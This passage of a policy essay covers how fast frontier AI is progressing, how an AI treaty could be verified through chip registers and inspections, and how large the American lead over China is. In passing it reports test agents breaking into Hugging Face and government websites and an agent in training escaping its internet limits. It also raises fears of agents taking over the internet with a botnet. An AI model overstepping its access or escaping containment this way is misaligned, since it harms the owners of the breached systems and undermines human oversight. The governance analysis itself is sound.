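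Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This fear is reasonable in a race, but removing the evidence leaves governments without what they would need to judge how little time they have.

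AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues ask when an acceleration would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if developers got no more chips or researchers. Better AI helps people find more efficient algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The acceleration sustains itself only if AI's help grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty.

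The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On the estimates it uses, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. Its threshold implies that research productivity must also roughly double each time, or progress slows down. If each point made research 15% more productive, 4.5 points would nearly double productivity, which is about enough. Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at around 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise productivity by only about half. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

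This is consistent with METR's finding, because developers are still adding chips and staff, and a company can speed up for a while without sustaining the acceleration on its own. The 9% is a rough estimate based partly on what companies report about their own engineers. It also seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

An experiment by METR gives another reason for doubt. Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per attempt to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and that human contributors would have needed roughly $2,500 for each 1%. These models weren't good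 enough to replace human researchers, though Opus 4.8 is already several releases old.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reads METR's report as showing that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to progress over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident in this because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Even if self-improvement never became self-sustaining, a treaty would go out of date in half the time if progress stayed at twice its earlier speed.

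### Can negotiators keep up?

Rapid progress can also push governments to act, because it can reveal dangers that might stay hidden for ten years with a slower technology. Amodei thinks that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers of AI were too unclear for anyone to write good laws against them. He writes that policymakers became unusually open to new rules after Mythos Preview made the danger to cybersecurity plain.

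Incidents can have a similar effect on companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and it rose faster after the break-in. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, although it isn't clear how much the break-in contributed.

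An incident shows states how powerful a technology is as well as how dangerous. Hiroshima, for example, made Stalin want a bomb sooner. Learning from accidents also depends on the early ones being small enough to recover from. If AI capabilities double every few months, there may be few small accidents before a large one.

Governments can bargain quickly once their leaders want a deal. The final talks on the nuclear test ban took less than two weeks, partly because scientists and diplomats had spent years preparing options for their leaders. Officials could prepare in the same way for AI, before there is any prospect of a treaty, by agreeing on what counts as a serious incident or how to test a model for dangerous abilities. They would soon have to replace some of the tests, but they would already know one another and have procedures for doing so.

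A treaty can also leave the details to a technical body. The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the AI Act without new legislation, much as the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits. Governments could also make the limit change by default. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit on training compute could fall by two thirds every year unless the members voted to stop it. Delay, which weakens the rules under an ordinary treaty, would then make them stricter.

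The United States and China would both have to trust such a body not to favour the other. Neither is likely to let outsiders tighten a limit just as its own developers are about to reach it, so each would probably want a veto, which could bring back the delays the body was meant to avoid. The body would also need recent information from inside the companies. METR's review of Anthropic took about two thirds of the latest doubling time, even though Anthropic had invited METR in. Inspectors from a joint body would have to work at least as fast at companies in both countries, and each company would have reason to fear that they were passing its secrets to the other country.

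## Can rival states check each other's AI development?

When a country lets a rival inspect it to prove that it is complying with an agreement, the rival may also learn how to hurt it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. It is also a problem for the *verification* of AI agreements, which is how the parties check each other's compliance.

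### How much must an inspector see?

Two rivals in an arms race would both save money if they agreed to stay level with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government could end the suspicion by letting its rival's inspectors in. Governments often refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles can also work out how to attack it.

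Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. Other countries therefore couldn't be sure that the programmes had ended, and this doubt contributed to the American invasion in 2003. A government that obstructs inspectors may have no forbidden weapons, although Iraq did plan to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

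In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while another watches it. A secret attempt costs *k* and has a probability *λ* of succeeding before the next check. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than getting caught. If the attempt hasn't succeeded yet, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. Success also reveals the cheating, so the deal ends either way, and the cheat loses *R*, the most that the other state could offer it for complying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state keeps its word if

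[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *R* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Suppose that *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding between checks, the watcher must detect it at least 22% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the watcher must detect it about 63% of the time. A faster technology therefore needs either closer inspections or more frequent ones, which leave a cheat less time between checks.

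The inspected state also has a limit, because beyond some value of *τ* the watcher would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. If that limit were 50%, the two states could agree when the chance of quick success was 10% but not when it was 20%.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections gave away nothing useful to a rival, states could always reach a deal by inspecting often enough, however tempting it was to cheat. This is why AI verification researchers put so much effort into checks that give away very little.

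Coe and Vaynman examine this problem in Iraq, the Cold War and the years between the world wars, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did agree to limit large warships, which their spies could count. A government that doesn't want a deal can use secrecy as an excuse, so secrecy may have been the real obstacle less often than records of such talks suggest.

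### Four technologies on two scales

Some technologies make this problem worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compare 24 military technologies on two properties. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

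| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Easily | For a few tasks |
| Uranium enrichment | With difficulty | For a few tasks |
| Biological research since 1953 | With difficulty | Little by armies, widely by civilians |
| Frontier AI | With difficulty | Widely by civilians, and increasingly by armies |

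Long-range missiles became easier to check during the Cold War. In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its space programme. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, it kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger, different rockets into space from well-known sites. American analysts could then tell the two kinds of rocket apart without inspectors. Better satellites also helped, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets was itself important. If they are right, rivals might also make AI easier to check by building it differently, for example by keeping frontier training in separate data centres.

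A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. They learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear technology, but they also saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they weren't building a bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons could therefore accept intrusive inspections.

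Biological research is as hard to interpret as enrichment and much more widespread. Dangerous microbes are invisible to the naked eye, and scientists use the same equipment to study diseases and to make weapons. Vaynman and Volpe place biology since 1953 in their "dead zone", along with drones, cyberweapons, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. Inspectors of these technologies would have to see a great deal and would learn too much. Of the five, only biology has a ban, and it doesn't provide for inspections.

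Artificial intelligence isn't among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system will probably look like a civilian one from the outside, with any difference in its code. To find it, inspectors would need access to the inner workings of systems that armies and companies also use for many other things.

One of their cases casts doubt on this prediction. Chemical technology gets the same scores as biology since 1953, because both are hard to interpret, little used by armies and used throughout the civilian economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows intrusive inspections, within limits that chemical companies sought in order to protect their trade secrets. The two scores can't explain why governments accepted inspectors in chemical plants but not in biological laboratories, so a poor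 score may not rule out inspections of AI either.

An agreement on AI safety also wouldn't have to separate military from civilian use. It could require every very large model to pass the same tests, whether its developer meant it for a bank or an army. Inspectors would still have to find the large models and confirm the test results, which is difficult and would bring them close to valuable secrets, but they wouldn't have to judge anyone's intentions.

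Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could instead agree to ban certain uses of AI and watch for the effects of violations. The drawback is that states could respond only after the damage was done. They might accept this for a cyberattack that a country could recover from, but it would not help against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

### What is visible from outside?

A trained model fits on a few disks, but training one at the frontier takes an industrial site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes checking AI development by accounting for the chips. It focuses on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Frontier developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so inspectors could leave universities and small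 companies alone.

Chips are easier to track than the other things AI needs. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any space. Advanced chips also come from few suppliers, mainly Nvidia and factories in Taiwan. Large data centres can show up in satellite images, including infrared ones, and they need other specialised equipment whose suppliers keep records.

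A state that finds a rival's data centre learns little about what the chips there are doing. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release any frontier model until it had passed a test of whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Baker and colleagues' framework implies four ways to cheat. A developer could submit a false account of how it made its model. It could describe the model honestly and hope nobody noticed that it had failed the test. It could secretly train a second model in a known data centre. Or it could use a data centre that nobody knew about.

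A rational country that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, but a 95% chance of detecting each of the other three methods, the system would catch such a country about 30% of the time. Even perfect tests of declared models would not help if the country could hide 20,000 chips in a mountain.

### Counting chips and visiting sites

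Inspectors could keep a register of advanced chips to find hidden data centres. Each chip would leave the factory with an identity that is hard to forge, and its owners would report its location until they destroyed it. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to check their reported locations. Buyers of small numbers of chips could be exempt. The biggest gap would be chips sold before the register began, though inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

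Site inspections would support the register. Satellite images and suppliers' records could point inspectors to suspicious buildings. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear plants during construction for hidden rooms and pipes, and AI inspectors could check data centres in the same way. Cameras could later show whether anyone moved the chips or tampered with them. A country might still put a data centre underground or underwater, but it would need unusual contractors, who might reveal it.

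American export controls may have made a chip register harder to set up, because they have encouraged China to build its own supply chain, whose chips Americans can't easily count. Baker and colleagues think verification could eventually replace some of the controls, because a government that could see how buyers used its chips would have less reason to ban sales to a whole country. In return, China would have to let foreigners monitor its data centres, and it might prefer to rely on Huawei.

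### Checking the work without taking the model

Inspectors could test a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating small parts of the training. The developer would keep its code, its data and copies of the unfinished model from different stages. Inspectors would choose some stretches of training at random and rerun them on a small group of trusted computers. If they started from the same point with the same data, they should get roughly the same result as the developer did.

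Neither side would have to trust the other with these computers. The inspecting country would supply and guard the chips so the developer couldn't rig them, while the developer's country would control the room around them so the inspectors couldn't take the model. The computers could then run the agreed safety tests and report only "pass" or "fail".

Random samples can be quite effective. If a developer faked 5% of its training record and inspectors repeated 60 randomly chosen stretches of the training, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, assuming they would recognise it. But researchers have found ways to produce convincing records of training that never happened, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such records among the unsolved problems.

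Repeating the declared work wouldn't reveal work that the developer left out. To detect that, inspectors could measure a data centre's total computing, for example with power meters, and compare it with the declared jobs. Suppose 100,000 chips run for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and the declared jobs account for 8.5 million. The missing 500,000 chip-days could keep about 5,500 chips busy for all 90 days. But an inspector whose estimates could be off by 6% might not notice the gap, and in a country with a million chips, the same percentage error could hide ten times as much computing.

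Other devices, called *network taps*, could copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips and compare it with what the declared work should produce. They would give inspectors a closer view than power meters, but monitoring all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Keeping errors small might require both kinds of device on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Installing one per rack of computers would be cheaper but less accurate. Each country would also want to take some of the devices apart to check that they weren't spying on it.

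The chips could also keep the records themselves. Some already have *secure boot*, which allows a chip to run only approved system software. Some also have *Confidential Computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing it to each other. With stronger versions of these features, a chip could sign a record of every model it helped train. The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

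Monitoring built into AI chips would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but current chips aren't secure enough for two hostile governments to rely on. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official security rating. Many chip flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

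Some proposals go further and would build chips that block forbidden work. This would solve much of the problem of hidden data centres, because a stolen or smuggled chip would soon stop working. But whoever controlled the mechanism could switch off another country's AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give its rival that power. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce this risk. Alternatively, each country could license its own chips while the other watched, so that both could see violations but neither could switch off the other's chips.

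### Asking the people who know

Training a frontier model takes a lot of people, and some of them might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529 and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and run data centres.

An agreement could let employees see part of what their company told the inspectors and meet the inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Anonymous reporting and cash rewards might encourage more of them to speak. Inspectors could also interview employees separately about a narrow list of subjects and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies would keep spying with or without an agreement.

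These methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The huge staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme kept its true scale secret for years. A government could also limit a secret AI project to a small, closely watched group. As AI takes over more of the research, such a project would need fewer people, so there would be fewer witnesses.

### What could states use now?

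Baker and colleagues group these methods into "six layers": features inside chips, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence work. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement without the others. They reached this view from published research and interviews with 18 experts, and their paper hasn't gone through formal peer review. The methods were at very different stages when the paper appeared in July 2025:

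| Method | Readiness in mid-2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work | In use | Expensive, and hard to prove to others |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable at short notice | Staff may stay silent or lie |
| Satellite images and cameras | In use for other purposes | Don't show what chips compute |
| Chip register | A design that needs little new technology | Must trace chips already sold |
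| Repeating samples of training | In research | Developers may fake the records |
| Security features in chips | In some chips, with limited trials | Attackers can probably break them |
| Power meters and network taps for checking AI work | Mostly designs | Measurement errors and unfinished software |

If the United States and China signed an agreement before the technical methods were ready, they would have to rely mainly on people and spies to check compliance. Once engineers had developed and tested power meters and network taps, the two countries could add them to existing data centres. Secure chips would take longer, because companies would have to design them and then replace the old ones.

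Money for this research has been scarce. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of hardware check, and another $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for a broader range. Most of the technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention in early 2025. Security researchers usually assume that they can trust the chip's manufacturer or the data centre's owner, but an inspector has to assume that a government might have ordered both to cheat.

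Using several methods would help even if none was reliable. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. One method can also make another harder to evade, because a country that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. But a government good at keeping secrets could defeat several methods at once, so the real chance of detection would probably be lower than 87.5%.

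### What would chip counts miss?

Accounting for chips gets less useful as algorithms improve. If developers need a third as much compute each year to build the same model, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years, which is close to the smallest projects that Baker and colleagues hope to detect. Verification could show governments what the newest models can do, so that they have time to prepare defences before everyone can build such models, but Baker and colleagues don't think it can keep a capability out of reach forever. Governments could gain more time by limiting chip production, but that would be expensive.

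Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many smaller data centres, which satellites are less likely to spot. A good chip register would still cover these sites. The register would fail if developers learned to train frontier models on thousands of ordinary home computers, though such a network would involve many people who could report it.

Chips that train AI models can also run weather forecasts or customer service chatbots. Because a developer could disguise forbidden training as ordinary work like this, inspectors would have to check computers that hold the private data of companies with no part in the race, and those companies would have good reason to object.

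Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so most of these methods would miss someone who stole a dangerous model and ran a few copies. An agreement might let states detect every large training run and still fail to stop a small group from using a finished model to attack a power grid.

### Harder than missiles, easier than biology?

Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism is justified for agreements on how armies use AI. A country can copy a model in minutes and adapt it for military use on a few chips, and satellites could not detect the change. The superpowers could count each other's missile silos without asking permission, but an AI agreement would need much more cooperation, even if it covered only the largest training runs.

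Baker and colleagues have the better argument on those training runs. A laboratory can make a biological weapon with ordinary equipment in an unremarkable building, but a frontier developer needs a huge number of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. Inspectors can therefore count chips, much as they track enriched uranium. The comparison is imperfect because far more businesses want AI chips than need enriched uranium.

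How much monitoring an agreement needs depends on its terms as well as on the technology. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than banning them, because one hidden bomb matters less to a country that already has a hundred. Similarly, an agreement to slow frontier training could survive even if each side secretly trained a few small models. A ban on superintelligence would need much stricter checks, because a government wouldn't accept a 6% error in a power meter if it thought one hidden project could give its rival a decisive advantage.

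## Could one country slow down without losing its lead?

A country that can't yet verify what its rival is doing could still slow down alone if it were far enough ahead. In most of the formal models, a larger lead gives the leader more room for safety. Amodei applied this idea to the United States in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". How much time this gives the United States depends on the size of its lead and on whether China would keep up its pace.

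### What Amodei proposed

Some researchers called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks another year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety.

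He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants every frontier company to admit independent evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company laptops and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would require the American government to waive its antitrust rules, and he wants democracies to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. As Infobae points out, this let others watch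 the company but didn't oblige it to slow down.

The essay also proposes ways to widen the American lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked the government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, objects that he wants the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the lead is meant to give American companies time for safety, but they make it hard to convince China that the slowdown isn't part of a plan to hold it back.

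### What the companies did next

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that September after several security failures, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*. In one failure, an agent in training found a gap in the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Agents had also got into government websites without permission. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that at the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause had ended, although OpenAI had since announced more powerful models.

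On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

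Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones, although it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders have few ways to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, and it released two updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

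Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

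The proposal would measure capability using *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The proposal also names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

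In September, Altman wrote that pacing was worth its downsides and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. By November, he and Brockman were emphasising the downsides. They wrote that OpenAI often has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. American companies therefore have some of the same trouble trusting one another that governments have, even though they work under the same laws and some are in the same city.

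### One training run or a whole field?

Anthropic delayed one of its training runs, which slows AI much less than a national slowdown would. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or in the world. One company's delay does this only until a competitor reaches that level. If Google would have reached it two weeks after Anthropic, a six-week delay at Anthropic would delay the US by only two weeks.

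Google didn't appear to be waiting. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Pretraining also takes up less of a developer's computing than it used to. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training rose from about 5% to 55%. Anthropic could therefore spend the six weeks improving models it already had, but the delay will probably also push back every model built on the new one.

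When one company waits, it may lose customers to its American competitors, but the country loses little of its lead over China. If a law made all the companies wait, none would fall behind the others, but the country might lose ground to China. The objection about China is therefore much stronger against Amodei's proposed law than against Anthropic's delay.

### How far ahead is the United States?

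Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch compares public release dates, so its estimate can miss a lead from models that a company has not released. Anthropic, for example, held back its Mythos model from February to June. Chinese developers tend to release their models sooner, so a December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, adds two months to Epoch's estimate.

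The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated what the lead would be if China couldn't copy. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute estimates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to Epoch's figure.

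| Estimate of the lead | Length | Basis | Share used by six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months | Public release dates | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk | 9 months | Epoch's figure plus two months for unreleased models | About a seventh |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6–12 months | His own judgement | About a ninth to a quarter |
| Institute for Progress, without distillation | 13 months | Difference in compute | About a tenth |

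Amodei's figure comes from his November essay, which CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes. Most of the lead would remain even if every American developer stopped for six weeks while China continued at full speed, as the last column assumes.

These figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk builds on Epoch's number. Epoch had little evidence about how much distillation helps, and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in coding by AI agents, which matters a great deal for cyberattacks and automated AI research.

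### Why a follower slows down too

ChinaTalk uses the term *drafting* for all the ways in which Chinese developers benefit from being slightly behind, just as a cyclist who rides close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort. Distillation is one of these ways. A follower can also use methods that others have already shown to work, hear about new ideas, steal a model, or buy specialised training data more cheaply a few months later. If a company waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same data, it has more money left for other things than an otherwise identical company that bought the data earlier.

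If the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind American developers on their own, but copying always halves the gap, leaving them 6.5 months behind. If all American developers then stopped improving their models for six months while the Chinese carried on, the gap without copying would fall to 7 months, and copying would halve it to 3.5. The six-month pause would therefore shorten the American lead by only three months.

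If Chinese developers instead kept advancing at full speed, the lead would fall to half a month. By the same reasoning, if every American developer stopped for six weeks, the lead would shrink by about three weeks, or a tenth, compared with a fifth if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all.

The leader could also keep improving its models but wait longer before releasing them. With the same assumptions, the results are:

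| What American developers do | Lead in the best models, released or not | Lead in released models |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Stop improving models for six months | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Keep improving them but release them six months later | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |

ChinaTalk reaches similar conclusions without this calculation. It predicts that limits on inputs such as compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that release delays would preserve the true lead and perhaps increase it. Delaying releases gives developers more time to prevent misuse by the public, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would do less to prevent a loss of control during training or internal use.

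Limits on compute may also shorten the American lead less than they seem to. If a 16-fold compute advantage adds 13 months to the lead, each of its four doublings adds a little over three. American developers could then give up half their compute and lose about three months of lead, or about half that after accounting for copying. This assumes that every doubling adds the same amount, which is at best roughly true.

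### What could go wrong?

Copying might stop working. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these defences hold, China would fall further behind, but an American slowdown would shorten the lead by a full month for every month it lasted. In the example above, the United States would still be better off, because after a six-month stop it would be 7 months ahead, compared with 3.5 if copying still worked.

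But the defences may not hold. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through computers outside China, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. A coding agent has to show much of its work because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by Alibaba, compared with 16 million for all the Chinese companies in its February disclosure combined.

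A rival that stole the leader's model would catch up much faster than one that distilled it. Slowing down gives thieves more time to steal the leader's best model before a better one replaces it, so security matters more during a slowdown. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic decided to use part of its six weeks to protect its weights.

China might also get more chips, either by making them or by persuading the United States to sell them. A short slowdown leaves little time to build chip factories, but a government that expected a long one could prepare for it. However, ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could make up for fewer chips with cleverer methods. Chinese developers have found important ways to save compute, but American companies can use these too, and their larger supply of chips lets them run more experiments.

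Progress might also jump when a slowdown ends. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses "overhangs", in which AI progress builds up during a period of restraint and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it. If American companies kept buying chips during the slowdown, they might make up for lost time quickly. That would help them stay ahead of China but would undo some of the safety benefit.

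The most serious risk is that a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now. If recursive self-improvement began to accelerate AI progress sharply, a follower strong in coding might start it soon after the leader, or before a leader that had paused. The average lead in past years would be a poor guide to that situation.

Catching up is easier than overtaking. A developer that catches up has nobody left to copy, and a Chinese developer would then have to advance the frontier with a fraction of its American rivals' compute. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the worry is that China would advance the frontier a long way by itself.

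### Is China racing for the same prize?

The American lead matters most if China is trying to reach superintelligence first. China's best-known AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan, aims instead to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products and public services. Published in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, the plan calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no date for AGI or superintelligence. The plan is closer to Jeffrey Ding's theory of how technology makes countries powerful than to the dominance doctrine.

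If China mainly wants to lead in adopting AI, a pause in American pretraining would barely hurt the United States in that contest, since businesses can keep adopting existing models. But a country can catch up with one that stops even if it isn't racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies that want better products could still build dangerous models.

China is unlikely to slow down just because American companies do. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, the Chinese computer scientist Gao Wen said, "Development is paramount." In Chinese politics, "development" usually means economic growth and modernisation, so his remark suggests that an appeal to give up growth for safety would meet resistance. It isn't evidence of a race to superintelligence.

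In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence is largely an American one. He fears the story could help create the race it describes by convincing Chinese leaders who had been focusing on factories and hospitals that they have to compete for superintelligence too.

This argument doesn't rule out a secret Chinese project, and it may soon be out of date. Chinese leaders have heard American companies say that recursive self-improvement has already begun, and they could change their plans without announcing it.

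Chinese state media treated Amodei's September essay as an attempt to contain China. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily accused the American companies of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. The newspaper also compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

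They had some grounds for this. Amodei wrote that the democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", and his November essay still supported export controls. But in the same coverage, China Daily called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Two Chinese government bodies have also warned that AI might escape human control. State newspapers don't necessarily reveal what Chinese leaders think, but these papers objected to American companies keeping China behind and didn't claim that AI was safe.

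In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that a very large American lead could also provoke China to attack Taiwan or American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. The New Indian Express discusses a model by Roussel and colleagues in which a state that is behind may race while the leader pauses. According to the article, this ends when that state takes the danger more seriously, which chip controls don't achieve.

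### Will any lead feel large enough?

On a visit to Washington, Qian met people who wanted a larger lead before slowing down. She asked them how large it would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. In an article published in December 2026, she argues that the problem is largely psychological. The United States stays months ahead on general measures of AI, yet Americans keep finding other reasons to think that China is winning.

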